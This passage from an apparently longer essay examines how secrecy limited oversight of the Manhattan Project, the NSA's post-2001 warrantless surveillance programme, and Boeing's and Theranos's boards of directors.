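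Engel found the idea of the project so absurd that he might well have tried to end it if he had been told more, and earlier. Wellerstein writes that the project's leaders feared Congress because it could stop their work by cutting the funds or forcing a public debate, whereas German knowledge of it probably could not. This reason for secrecy is very different from keeping a weapon's design from an enemy. Members of Congress who had doubts also could not easily act on them. Engel took the department's silence as a bad sign, as Milgrom's sceptical customer would, but in wartime a real security rule would have produced the same silence, and most of his colleagues accepted the silence.

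Roosevelt had started the project because he feared a German bomb. Gosling writes that an intelligence mission dispelled this fear in 1944, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. If Congress had known about the project, it could have asked what the bomb was now for, and whether to use it on a country that was not close to having one. It might have given the same answer as Truman, but almost nobody in Congress could raise the question.

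### Senator Truman's committee

Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, led the committee best equipped to investigate. The Senate created it in 1941 to examine the defence programme and gave it subpoena power. In the Truman Library's *Oral History Interview*, Tolan recalled that senior officials came when congressional investigators called, because refusing risked a subpoena and bad publicity.

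In June 1943 the committee began asking about land the Army was buying near Pasco. According to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*, Groves had Stimson ask Truman to leave the site alone. Stimson telephoned on 17 June. By then Truman had asked the plant's managers to testify, according to History.com's *FDR’s secretary of war stifles Truman’s inquiry into suspicious defense plant* (2009). Truman agreed to drop the matter on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility for the project.

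The committee still showed some interest. Late in 1943 a Washington Post columnist wrote that the committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State, and the Office of Censorship had the story withdrawn before it spread far. According to Patterson's memorandum, the committee also once decided to visit Pasco, but the department refused to let it.

Truman still had his subpoena power, but he did not use it because Stimson, the Secretary of War, had truthfully told him there was a good reason not to. Stimson's acceptance of responsibility was a weak safeguard, because Truman could not find out whether anything had gone wrong for which Stimson should answer. Truman could have asked for less than a full inquiry, such as a private audit of land prices and labour costs by one or two trusted people. Patterson was ready to give Engel a similar arrangement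 in 1945. Such an audit would have caught ordinary waste at Hanford, which was the committee's business, without the auditors needing to know about plutonium.

### Truman becomes president

Truman became vice president in January 1945. The office gave him hardly any power over a weapons programme, but he might have to take over all the president's powers without warning. Roosevelt never included him in his inner circle of advisers. According to the Department of Energy, Truman did not know the Manhattan Project existed until Roosevelt died on 12 April. He did know from Stimson's call that the Army was hiding something near Pasco, so for him the secret was shallow, meaning that he knew there was a secret but not what it was.

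Truman received his first full briefing on 25 April, thirteen days into his presidency. Groves brought a 23-page memorandum on the project's history, plants and supplies of raw material, research in other countries, and the plan for using the bombs. Stimson brought three pages of his own, warning that the weapon might one day destroy civilisation and that the United States could not expect to remain the only country to have it. The meeting lasted 45 minutes at most. Groves remembered Truman interrupting to complain that he did not like to read papers, and Stimson answering that they could not put it more concisely. Wellerstein finds it hard to imagine anyone absorbing so much new material in that time.

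There is no sign that Stimson or Groves wanted to deceive Truman. They briefed a new president on three years of work about three months before the first bombs were used. If Roosevelt or Stimson had briefed him in January, he would have had the spring to ask questions and find advisers who did not depend on Groves. As it was, Groves wrote the directive of 25 July, which Truman approved. It ordered the Air Force to attack one of four cities as soon after 3 August as the weather allowed.

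Wellerstein thinks that Truman misunderstood what he had approved. On 25 July Truman wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one" and that soldiers and sailors, not women and children, were to be the victims. Most scholars have not taken this as his real belief, but Wellerstein does. He suggests that Truman mistook his conversation with Stimson about sparing Kyoto for a decision to spare civilians generally. The question remains open, because the journal may show what Truman wanted to believe rather than what he had understood.

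His second example is a telegram that Stimson showed Truman on 24 July. It gave dates for two bombs of the "tested type", one at about 6 August and another at about 24 August. The dates were accurate, but the telegram left out the uranium bomb, an untested design that would be ready at nearly the same time as the first of these. A reader who did not distinguish the two designs would have expected more than two weeks between attacks. Hiroshima and Nagasaki were bombed three days apart, on 6 and 9 August.

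On 10 August Groves told Marshall that the next bomb would be ready for use within about a week, ahead of schedule. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. According to the diary of Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, Truman said the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Truman had been entitled to give that order since April, and he gave it when he knew what the first two bombs had done and that another was nearly ready.

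### The scientists in Chicago

Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory knew what the bomb was but had no formal authority over its use, so they could only try to persuade someone who did. In June 1945 a committee there led by James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, warned in what became known as the Franck Report that a surprise attack on Japan would make other nations lose trust in the United States and hasten an arms race. The committee proposed first demonstrating the bomb to international observers in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington himself but did not get to see Stimson.

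By then the government had nearly made up its mind. The Interim Committee, which Stimson had formed to advise Truman on atomic policy, had considered and rejected a demonstration. *The Manhattan Project* gives their reasons: the bomb might be a dud, the Japanese might shoot down the aircraft or move American prisoners into the area, and the weapon would lose its shock value. Stimson passed the committee's advice to Truman on 6 June, five days before the date on the Franck Report. A panel of project scientists considered the use of the bomb again and reported on 16 June. Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* records that on 21 June the committee again recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning.

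People who knew the facts had therefore weighed the idea of a demonstration. But Truman seems not to have learned that scientists on the project disagreed about it. According to the Boston broadcaster WGBH, those who favoured a demonstration were denied a meeting with him, and he never knew of their reservations.

Leo Szilard, the physicist who had helped Einstein write to Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, organized a petition to Truman. The final version, dated 17 July 1945, asked the president not to use the bomb unless he had made public the terms he was offering Japan and Japan had refused them. Seventy people in Chicago signed it. They could not publish it because the bomb was secret, so they sent it through official channels. It went from Compton to Groves's deputy and then to Groves, who did not pass it to Stimson's office until 1 August. Truman was in Germany, and the petition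 did not reach him before the attack on Hiroshima.

Szilard also had trouble finding allies at other sites. He asked Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, to join him. Teller refused in a letter of 2 July, which he copied to Oppenheimer. Teller did not think it was his place to object to how the military used the weapon, but he wanted the government to lift the secrecy "at least as far as the broad issues of our work are concerned", so that the public could judge.

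Some of Groves's reasons for resisting all this were better than others. He argued in *Groves interview Fred Freed* (1963) that a demonstration would have lost the element of surprise, and that its proponents cared less than he did about the lives of American soldiers. He also disliked Szilard. In an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, he said that Szilard had wanted a committee of scientists to replace Bush and Conant, and had expected to dominate it. Truman might have agreed with Groves on the merits, but the petition to delay using the bomb had to go through Groves, the man most eager to use it.

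### How much of the secrecy was necessary

Some facts count in Groves's favour. The president had authorised the secrecy, and for most of the war there was a real fear that Germany was ahead. Nobody has produced evidence here that Groves was covering up fraud or failure. Telling legislators was also risky. Rayburn told a historian that he once came upon one of the seven briefed members talking to a reporter, and that the man looked guilty because he had given away the secret. Rayburn told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter didn't.

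The rules did not prevent leaks among the staff. According to a declassified official history cited in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Aftergood, 2014), security officers handled more than 1,500 cases in which project information reached unauthorised people, or about one for every eighty project workers in early 1945. They also handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk, and the total is partly due to the officers' diligence in pursuing trivial ones. In 1943 they investigated several southern clergymen who had mentioned uranium-235 in their sermons, and traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college.

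Espionage was more serious. Soviet agents obtained information from the Berkeley and Chicago laboratories, and then had more success at Los Alamos, where their sources included the physicist Klaus Fuchs and an Army sergeant, David Greenglass. Security officers did not learn of the Los Alamos espionage until after the war. When Truman told Stalin at the Potsdam conference on 24 July 1945 that the United States had an unusually destructive new weapon, Stalin already knew about it, though most members of Congress had not yet been told.

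Briefing Congress could still have done harm. The Army had let Fuchs, a spy, in on the secret, and a talkative congressman could have added to the damage, perhaps by alerting Germany, whose agents apparently learned nothing. Groves could also have pointed out that the worst losses came from Los Alamos, the one laboratory where Oppenheimer had relaxed the rules. But the cases of Truman and Fuchs suggest that compartmentalization worked better against people who obeyed it, as Truman did in 1943, than against people who did not. Legislators also had no use for most of what the spies stole. To decide whether to continue the project, they needed to know its purpose, cost and prospects, but not how the bomb was designed.

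### Security, efficiency or control

Most of the scientists who worked under these rules thought they hindered the work. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, complaining that the policy meant doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back". Szilard told Congress after the war that the policy had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because nobody had put together the facts showing that enough uranium-235 could be produced. Most of that delay must have come before Groves arrived, though, since separating uranium-235 was already part of the plan by then. Franck, who had more reason than most to resent the secrecy, conceded in September 1945 that the officers had had to be unrelenting, but he still thought the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and time.

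Stanley Goldberg, a historian of science who was writing a biography of Groves, was more impressed by the organisation than by the complaints. *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?* (Isenstein, 1995) reports that Goldberg began with the usual picture of a blundering bureaucrat and came to think that Groves "was a genius at putting large organizations together". Groves divided a vast task into manageable pieces and then reassembled them. According to the summary of *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995), he understood that the scientists' work was crucial but only one of many components. Rules that exasperated physicists might therefore have suited a project that consisted largely of construction and manufacturing.

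Robert S. Norris, another biographer, also puts Groves at the centre, calling him the project's "indispensable man" in the subtitle of *Racing for the Bomb*. But someone could accept that judgement of Groves and still think the project would have done as well with looser rules.

Wellerstein places more weight on control, and he finds that officials besides Groves wanted it too. In February 1942, before the Army took over, the Navy refused Compton a security clearance because he had signed some petitions. Bush overrode the refusal, reasoning that it was safer to have such people inside the project, under oath and observation, and that if a bomb ever looked imminent the government might take in "practically every physicist in the country" with relevant knowledge. Wellerstein describes this as using secrecy to control people. The National Counterintelligence Center reports a related suspicion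 among British officials, who thought the Americans were using compartmentalization as a convenient excuse to withhold information from them.

The official account in *The Manhattan Project* is close to Wellerstein's, although its tone is approving. It calls secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because secrecy allowed decisions "with little regard for normal peacetime political considerations". As long as Groves had the White House behind him, he knew the money would come.

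These explanations fit different groups of people. Efficiency might justify telling chemists only what their own work required, but they would not have worked less hard if the Speaker of the House had known about the bomb. Security is a better reason for keeping the project secret from legislators, but it doesn't explain when the War Department chose to tell a few of them. The department briefed the House leaders in February 1944 because it needed $600 million, even though a leak could have done great harm at a time when Allied intelligence thought Germany might be well advanced towards a bomb of its own.

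## The US surveillance programme after 2001: overseers briefed but unable to use what they heard

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the White House told a few overseers about a secret surveillance programme, much as the War Department had told a few legislators about the atomic bomb. By then the United States had many more ways of checking such a project. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the government generally needed an order from a special court to intercept communications inside the country. Both houses of Congress had intelligence committees, and the Justice Department had an office that reviewed the legality of presidential orders. The National Security Agency (NSA), which ran the programme, had its own inspector general. All of these bodies kept their formal authority, but none of them forced a change on an unwilling White House until March 2004.

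Most of what the public knows about this comes from the inspectors general of five agencies, whom Congress told in 2008 to review the programme. They published a summary, the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (Offices of the Inspectors General, 2009). The government released a redacted version of their classified report (Offices of the Inspectors General, 2009) in April 2015, after The New York Times sued for it. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General (2016) announced a further declassified version the following January.

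The inspectors general interviewed about 200 people, but several central figures declined or did not respond, including John Ashcroft, the attorney general; John Yoo, the Justice Department lawyer who wrote the early legal opinions; and David Addington, the vice president's counsel. The account of the 2004 dispute therefore relies heavily on officials who objected and on notes they took at the time, although Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, also gave his side.

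### Whom the White House read in

President George W. Bush first authorised the programme, code-named STELLARWIND, on 4 October 2001. It let the NSA intercept communications without a court order if the agency had probable cause to believe that one party was engaged in international terrorism. The agency could also collect telephone and internet metadata (records of who contacted whom and when) in bulk. Bush renewed the authorisation every 30 to 60 days.

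Addington drafted the first authorisation with technical advice from Michael Hayden, the NSA's director. According to Hayden, no other NSA staff helped draft it, and the Justice Department took no part in his discussions with Addington. Ashcroft learned of the programme on the day he certified its "form and legality". No law required his certification, but Gonzales thought it would reassure the NSA and the private companies that cooperated. He also thought it would be useful for "purely political considerations" if Congress or an inspector general later reviewed the programme. Hayden took Ashcroft's signature as assurance that the programme was lawful and that the department had reviewed it.

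Hayden could clear people who worked on operations, but he needed White House approval to clear members of Congress, judges or the NSA's inspector general. Gonzales said that Bush personally decided every request to clear someone from outside operations. This made it easier to clear the people who ran the programme than those who might question it.

| Overseer | When the White House granted access | Who remained outside |
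|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | 4 October 2001 | His deputy and his chief of staff |
| Four leaders of the congressional intelligence committees | 25 October 2001 | Most other members of Congress |
| Presiding judge of the surveillance court | 31 January 2002 | The court's other judges, until January 2006 |
| NSA inspector general | August 2002 | Not applicable: other staff of his office also gained access |
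| Head of the Office of Legal Counsel | 17 November 2003 | His predecessor, who never gained access |
| Deputy attorney general | Early 2004 | His predecessor, who never gained access |

The NSA's general counsel at the time said that Bush would not allow anyone to brief the inspector general before August 2002. Hayden did not remember why, but he thought it would have been inappropriate to brief him before operations had settled down. He recalled having to "make a case" to the White House. Once the inspector general had access, his office carried out three investigations and ten reviews. It found no intentional misuse, but it did find, for example, that analysts were still monitoring some telephone numbers they should have dropped. These reviews mainly checked whether staff were following the president's authorisation. The Justice Department was responsible for deciding whether the authorisation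 itself was lawful.

### The department's one lawyer

The department's Office of Legal Counsel normally puts its opinions through a rigorous review by colleagues, but Yoo was the only lawyer there with access to the programme until he left in May 2003. His superior for most of that time, Jay Bybee, learned from the news media that Yoo had worked on it.

Yoo's first opinion on the programme is dated 2 November 2001, four weeks after the programme began. In it, he acknowledged that the opinion had not gone through the usual editing and review because the subject was sensitive and time was short. FISA was, by its own terms, the only lawful basis for this kind of surveillance, but Yoo argued that reading it that way would unconstitutionally restrict the president's power to defend the country. He also argued that Congress had not clearly said it wanted to restrict the president on national security.

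His successors found three serious faults in this work:

- FISA allows surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war. This suggests that Congress had considered wartime and intended the law to apply then, but Yoo did not mention it.
- He did not discuss *Youngstown*, a 1952 Supreme Court decision that is a leading authority on how the Constitution divides power between the president and Congress.
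- He did not accurately describe some of what the NSA was doing.

A colleague who knew the law could have pointed out the first two omissions without learning anything about the NSA's methods. Yoo had already written opinions on hypothetical surveillance that autumn, so he could have asked colleagues to comment on the legal argument as a hypothetical. Only someone with access to the programme could have noticed that his description of it was wrong.

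The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that it was "extraordinary and inappropriate" to rely on one lawyer, and that the White House's restrictions had undermined the department's ability to do its job. He also said Ashcroft was responsible for recognising that the review needed more people. Ashcroft had unsuccessfully asked the White House to give his deputy, Larry Thompson, and his chief of staff access to the programme. Gonzales recalled Ashcroft complaining that their exclusion was "inconvenient", but said he never got the impression that it made the department's advice worse. Because Ashcroft gave no interview, nobody could establish how hard he had pressed the White House.

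Yoo wrote in his book *War by Other Means* that the department had hired him specifically to supervise its legal work on foreign affairs and national security. Bybee called him "articulate and brilliant". But even an able lawyer can miss a section of a statute, or give it too little weight because he agrees with his client, and Yoo had nobody to correct him. The department also had him assess whether it had to disclose material from the programme to defendants in terrorism trials. No lawyer responsible for those prosecutions had access to the programme until mid-2004.

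Secrecy also affected the evidence for renewing the programme. Each renewal rested partly on a memorandum about the terrorist threat, which the Office of Legal Counsel used to judge whether surveillance without warrants was still reasonable. At first, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) analysts who wrote the memoranda knew nothing of the programme or how their work would be used. The CIA director's chief of staff added a closing paragraph, originally supplied by the White House, that recommended the surveillance. If the agency's lawyers thought a draft made too weak a case, they asked the analysts for more. Staff who later took over the task called the results "scary memos", but also said the evidence of a threat was overwhelming. Their inspector general considered the later process reasonable.

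### The court's one judge

The programme was designed to work without the surveillance court, but information from it soon appeared in ordinary applications for court orders. James Baker, who headed the Justice Department office that prepared those applications, gained access to the programme only after "strange, unattributed" language made him suspicious. The presiding judge, Royce Lamberth, was briefed in January 2002, and his successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, was briefed that May.

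Kollar-Kotelly made some use of what she learned, telling the department to remove information obtained through the programme from its applications and to warn her when this weakened the case for surveillance. But when she asked about the president's legal authority, she got a letter signed by Yoo, which she could read at the White House but not keep. According to the Offices of the Inspectors General, the letter essentially repeated his November 2001 opinion. She said it gave a broad overview and did not analyse the specifics of the programme. She was therefore relying on the same unreviewed argument as the attorney general.

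She also asked the White House to brief more judges, without success. For a time she had to handle all the affected applications herself. Baker had to ask his own lawyers to change their applications without explaining why, and he told them they didn't have to sign anything that made them uncomfortable.

### What Senator Rockefeller could do

Hayden and his successor at the NSA gave 49 briefings to members of Congress and their staff between October 2001 and January 2007, 17 of them before the press revealed the programme in December 2005. Hayden said the briefings lasted as long as people had questions, and that nobody suggested stopping the programme.

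John Rockefeller of West Virginia became the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2003 (UPI, 2005) and had his first briefing on 17 July. According to Talking Points Memo, he could not discuss it with his staff or other senators, even those on his committee. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney the same day. The Lear Center's *Read Rockefeller's Letter* explains that he wrote by hand because he could not tell even a typist, and that he kept a sealed copy.

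Rockefeller's letter, which Media Matters (2006) quoted, raised "profound oversight issues". He pointed out that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult staff or counsel. He concluded, "I feel unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse, these activities" (CBS News, *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan*). James Risen found no evidence that Cheney ever replied, according to a passage from his book *State of War* quoted by EFF.

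When Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, said in a statement that senators had significant tools for influencing the executive and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2005). Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller could have kept pressing Cheney for permission to consult a lawyer, or raised the matter with Roberts, one of the few people he could talk to. But to cut a budget or change a law, Rockefeller needed the votes of senators who knew nothing about the programme.

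The briefings were also useful to the White House. After the programme became public, Bush and his advisers suggested that Congress had vetted it in these meetings, but several of the Democrats who had attended denied this. A legislator who hears a secret under such conditions and does nothing may later seem to have approved of it.

### The lawyers who came next

When Yoo left the Justice Department in 2003, the White House chose another of the department's lawyers, Patrick Philbin, to take over his work on the programme. Philbin noticed the missing 15-day provision. In August he told Ashcroft that the legal analysis had problems but its conclusions were probably right, and advised him to keep certifying the programme while Philbin wrote a new opinion.

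Philbin pressed Addington to let Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, into the programme, and Addington did so in November. The two lawyers found an argument they thought better than Yoo's, that Congress had authorised some of this surveillance when it authorised military force after the attacks. But the argument did not cover everything the NSA was doing. In December Goldsmith told Addington and Gonzales of his doubts, and they said they would "agree to pull the plug" if the problems were serious enough.

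Goldsmith also wanted access for James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, because he thought he would need Comey's help to persuade the White House. According to Goldsmith's notes, Addington and Gonzales "bristled" at the idea. They gave way in late January, and Comey agreed with Goldsmith once he had been briefed. Ashcroft agreed too on 4 March 2004, but he was hospitalised with severe pancreatitis later that day, leaving Comey in charge.

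The next day Gonzales asked for a letter confirming that Yoo's opinions covered the programme. Goldsmith, Philbin and Comey reread the opinions, compared them with what the NSA was doing, and decided that the opinions did not cover it. They told the White House that certain activities had to stop. By Comey's account, Cheney warned him at a meeting on 9 March that refusing to recertify the programme would put thousands of lives at risk. Comey said that he could not support it without changes.

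On 10 March Cheney, Gonzales and other officials met eight congressional leaders, including Roberts and Rockefeller, to tell them about the impasse. They did not invite anyone from the Justice Department, so the leaders heard about its objections from officials who disagreed with those objections. Gonzales said the consensus was that the programme should continue. Rockefeller, Nancy Pelosi and Tom Daschle later disputed his account, and the inspectors general did not interview the leaders to settle the matter.

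That evening Gonzales and Andrew Card, the president's chief of staff, took the renewal to Ashcroft's hospital room for him to sign. Comey testified that Ashcroft, who was very ill, stated his objections strongly and then pointed to Comey as the acting attorney general. Card later said that he and Gonzales had followed the president's directions and had not known that Comey was acting attorney general. Goldsmith's memorandum on Comey's authority, dated five days before the hospital visit, lists Gonzales as receiving a copy.

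Bush renewed the programme the next morning with Gonzales's certification instead of the department's. Comey and Goldsmith drafted letters of resignation, as did Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI. On 12 March Bush spoke to Comey and Mueller separately. Comey had the impression that nobody had fully informed Bush of the department's concerns, although Bush's staff had known of them "for weeks". On 17 March Bush decided to modify some of the activities and end others.

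Ashcroft's change of mind is good evidence that information mattered. He held the same office throughout and certified the programme for more than two years. In a May 2004 memorandum, he wrote that he had been under a "misimpression" about some of the NSA's activities when he certified it, until Philbin and Goldsmith explained them to him. However, other things had also changed. The attacks were further in the past, and Goldsmith took a narrower view of presidential power than Yoo.

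Information alone was also not enough. The president could renew the programme without the Justice Department's certification, and did. Goldsmith advised Comey that Bush's decision on the programme's legality bound the whole executive branch. The threat to resign probably had more effect, and it was powerful because several senior officials knew the facts and could act together. If Yoo had resigned alone in 2002, hardly anyone in the department could have known why.

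### The case for so much secrecy

The administration argued that it was protecting a way of finding terrorists. Hayden said that the FISA process was too slow, and that the programme would almost certainly have identified two of the September 11 hijackers had it existed in time. The administration also pointed out that leaders of both parties had known about it. But members of both parties were also dissatisfied. In June 2006 the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee complained to Cheney that the administration's position on the programme denigrated Congress's constitutional authority.

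The benefits of the surveillance are hard to measure. One FBI study of a sample of the programme's leads found that 1.2% made a significant contribution, such as identifying a terrorist. A second study, of leads from August 2004 to January 2006, found none that did. Mueller still thought the programme useful and would not judge it by "the percentage of hits". Secrecy seems to have reduced its value, since CIA officials complained that too few working-level staff had access to make full use of it.

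Protecting the method was a weak reason to exclude the deputy attorney general or the surveillance court's other judges, who handled secret intelligence in their jobs. Hayden explained the first authorisation to a conference room of 80 to 90 people, while only three people at the Justice Department, not counting the FBI, had access until 2003. Adding Bybee and Thompson would hardly have increased the risk of a leak.

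Some officials may have feared that a court or Congress would refuse permission. In July 2004 Kollar-Kotelly approved the bulk collection of internet metadata under FISA, and officials said her order gave them all the authority they had wanted. In 2007 another judge was stricter, and the NSA had to monitor far fewer foreign numbers and addresses. Congress then changed the law, and by 2008 it had given the government broader power to intercept international communications than Bush had claimed for the part of the programme he made public.

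Congress might have done something similar in 2001. In the days after the attacks, the House Intelligence Committee asked the NSA to help it draft an amendment to FISA that would let the president order surveillance without a court order. The NSA's general counsel wrote to Gonzales on 20 September to ask whether the idea had merit. The Offices of the Inspectors General found no record of a reply.

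## Boeing and Theranos: boards that relied on their executives

Senator Rockefeller could not consult a lawyer about the surveillance programme, but a company director needs no clearance and can ordinarily question engineers, hire advisers and read the files. Most directors of large companies are part-time, however, so the chief executive and her staff usually propose the agenda, write the papers and choose who presents them. Directors who tried to do all this themselves would end up running the company. But leaving it to executives lets them largely decide what the board discusses, even when they are hiding nothing.

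### How often directors ask for more

Most research on boards infers what happens in meetings from public events, such as the departure of a chief executive. For *What do boards really do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) read detailed minutes of 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings at eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. Each company supplied a year of minutes from the period 2007 to 2009.

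The boards disagreed with the chief executive only 2.5% of the time. In 99% of cases management offered them a single option, whereas in theories such as Adams and Ferreira's the board chooses between several projects. Directors asked for more information or a later update on 8% of the issues they discussed. Still, in 63% of meetings they asked for information, took some initiative or departed from the chief executive's proposal at least once.

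*What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011), an earlier version of the study, describes some of these meetings. Two chief executives asked their boards to approve expensive early-retirement plans. One gave a total cost without explaining which costs it included, and the board approved the plan almost at once. The other gave a detailed breakdown, and the directors asked which employees would qualify and whom the company would hire to replace them. They approved the plan only at the next meeting, once they had the answers. The second board may have asked for more information because the breakdown gave it details to ask about.

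At another company, the chief executive chose a new strategic partner and told the board afterwards, as an update. The directors did not vote until two meetings later, and then only on the legal papers. At a third company, the chief executive stopped giving the board its regular operating figures because they had become so bad. The directors took many months to agree that they wanted a different chief executive.

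These figures do not prove that the directors were badly informed. A board may approve nearly everything because the proposals are sensible, or because directors settle their objections before the vote. The minutes leave out private conversations and often do not show whether management supplied the information directors requested. The companies were also unusual because ministers appointed their directors, who typically earned between $185 and $350 a meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active, though they note that interviews at large American companies produced similar findings.

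Directors' share dealings provide some evidence against the investor Warren Buffett's frequent argument that executives keep independent directors in the dark. If he is right, these directors should do much worse than executives when they buy their own company's shares. Ravina and Sapienza, in *What Do Independent Directors Know?*, tested this with trades that American executives and directors reported between 1986 and 2003. Over the next 180 trading days, shares that executives bought beat the market by 12.1% on average, and those that independent directors bought beat it by about 10%. Independent directors who sold before bad news also did better than the market. The gap between directors and executives was widest at companies with the weakest governance and disappeared at those with the best.

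Independent directors, or at least those who trade, therefore seem to know a good deal about their companies. But this method detects only knowledge that helps predict a share price, and a director who knows that sales will beat the forecast may still not know that a sensor can fail.

### Boeing before the first crash

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders led by pension funds from New York and Colorado then sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf. The most detailed account of what the board knew is in Zurn (2021), *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, a Delaware Court of Chancery ruling that allowed the main claim against the directors to proceed.

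At that stage the judge had to accept the shareholders' specific allegations as true. The case settled before trial for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra. The allegations are better supported than most, since the shareholders had already obtained more than 44,000 documents from Boeing. But their lawyers chose which documents to rely on, so the account below is the shareholders' case and has not been proven.

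The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position tended to tip the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down. After a 2016 revision, MCAS could activate whenever a single external sensor indicated that the nose was too high, so one false reading could set it off. Boeing's analysts concluded that the result could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. But they assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, so they treated the danger as negligible.

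Boeing had no regular way to get this finding to its directors. The board had five standing committees, but none was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk in general but never discussed the MAX's safety during its development. An annual exercise to identify the company's biggest risks focused on production and finance. Staff could take concerns to an internal Safety Review Board, but middle managers handled those concerns and did not report them to the directors. John Briggs, a director who retired in 2011, said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

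Directors received a monthly business summary from the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and occasional presentations from other managers. These dealt mainly with production, sales and competitors. When the board approved the MAX in August 2011, directors asked about engine options, the schedule and customer contracts. According to three people who were there, nobody asked how larger engines would affect safety. The board then left the rest of the programme to the then chief executive, James McNerney, without requiring him to come back to the board.

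In the summer of 2018 a senior manager at the MAX factory wrote that "all my internal warning bells are going off" and that he hesitated to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. Some such complaints reached senior management, but none reached the board.

Most of this resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA. Even Muilenburg seems to have lacked some of the information. He began receiving detailed weekly reports of safety issues from engineers' meetings only in late 2019, and he eventually acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the MAX soon after the first crash.

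The directors argued that they had overseen safety partly by following the MAX's certification by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But the FAA was also badly informed. Boeing had not updated its safety assessment after it changed MCAS, and the FAA removed all mention of MCAS from its report on pilot training. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. In 2022 a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, of related fraud charges. Whoever was responsible, directors who treated the FAA's approval as an independent check were relying indirectly on what Boeing's own staff had told the agency.

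### What the directors heard between the crashes

The first crash, of a Lion Air flight from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killed 189 people. Muilenburg first wrote to the board about it a week later, in a half-page email. He mentioned a damaged airspeed indicator and said the company believed the MAX was safe, but did not mention MCAS. Over the next two days, Boeing warned airlines that a false sensor reading could push the nose down, and the FAA declared that "an unsafe condition exists". The FAA estimated that the existing fleet would have a fatal crash every two to three years unless Boeing changed MCAS. Boeing's own assessment was consistent with the FAA's estimate, but management did not brief the directors on the danger.

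On 12 November The Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS from airlines and pilots. Arthur Collins, a director, sent Muilenburg a summary and wrote that he was sure Muilenburg would brief the board. In a memo to the directors the next day, Muilenburg called the article "categorically false" and blamed the flight crew for the crash.

Muilenburg then invited the directors to an optional telephone call on 23 November, for which there are no minutes. In its talking points, management explained MCAS, said that false sensor data had contributed to the crash, described a coming software update, and denied that Boeing had intentionally withheld anything. The shareholders' lawyer objected that these were only a draft, so nobody can be sure what the directors heard. If Muilenburg followed the talking points, the directors knew about the software by late November.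 But they still lacked the estimate of how often the MAX would crash, which they most needed to decide whether to ground it.

At its regular two-day meeting in December, the board allotted five minutes to a legal memo that included the crash and another five to eight items, including delays in delivering the MAX. In January Muilenburg wrote that Boeing was "exploring potential 737 MAX software enhancements" that would "further improve" safety. His February summary did not mention the crash. On 25 February the directors decided to delay any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished or the board thought one appropriate. Thirteen days later a MAX belonging to Ethiopian Airlines crashed, killing 157 people.

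Ignorance is a weaker excuse for the directors in this period than in earlier years. MCAS had been what Pozen calls a deep secret, at least in its effect on them, but after the Journal's article they knew what to ask about. Zurn found no evidence in the documents that any director had sought more written information about MCAS, the sensor or pilot training. The directors replied that the board had extensive reporting systems, discussed safety as one of the company's values and inspected the factories. In Zurn's view, these activities mostly served production and the company's relations with the FAA.

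The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March. Two days later Collins suggested that the directors devote a whole meeting to quality and safety. He recalled that Medtronic, a medical-device company he had run, began every board meeting with product safety. He also wanted to avoid any impression that the board had lost confidence in management.

In April the directors spent more than two hours on the MAX and heard for the first time from the vice-presidents responsible for engineering and for safety in the airliner division. In May a new committee made the first formal request for information about the causes of the crashes. By October the board had a working system of safety reports, and the directors had needed no new legal powers to do any of this.

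### Theranos and its directors

Theranos, a blood-testing company founded by Elizabeth Holmes, claimed it could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. In a 2018 civil complaint, the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Theranos's own device had performed only about a dozen of the more than 200 tests the company offered. The company used other manufacturers' machines for the rest.

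John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed Theranos, wrote in *Bad Blood* (2018) that Holmes discouraged the engineers who built an early device from talking directly to the chemists whose tests it had to run, so that only she had a full view of its development. By 2013 Theranos kept conventional machines in one laboratory and its own devices in another. According to Carreyrou, staff showed a state inspector the conventional laboratory that year and had orders not to enter or leave the other one during the visit.

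Theranos separated its teams much as Groves had, though it faced only commercial rivals, not enemy spies. As a result, hardly anyone besides Holmes could have told a director whether the whole system worked.

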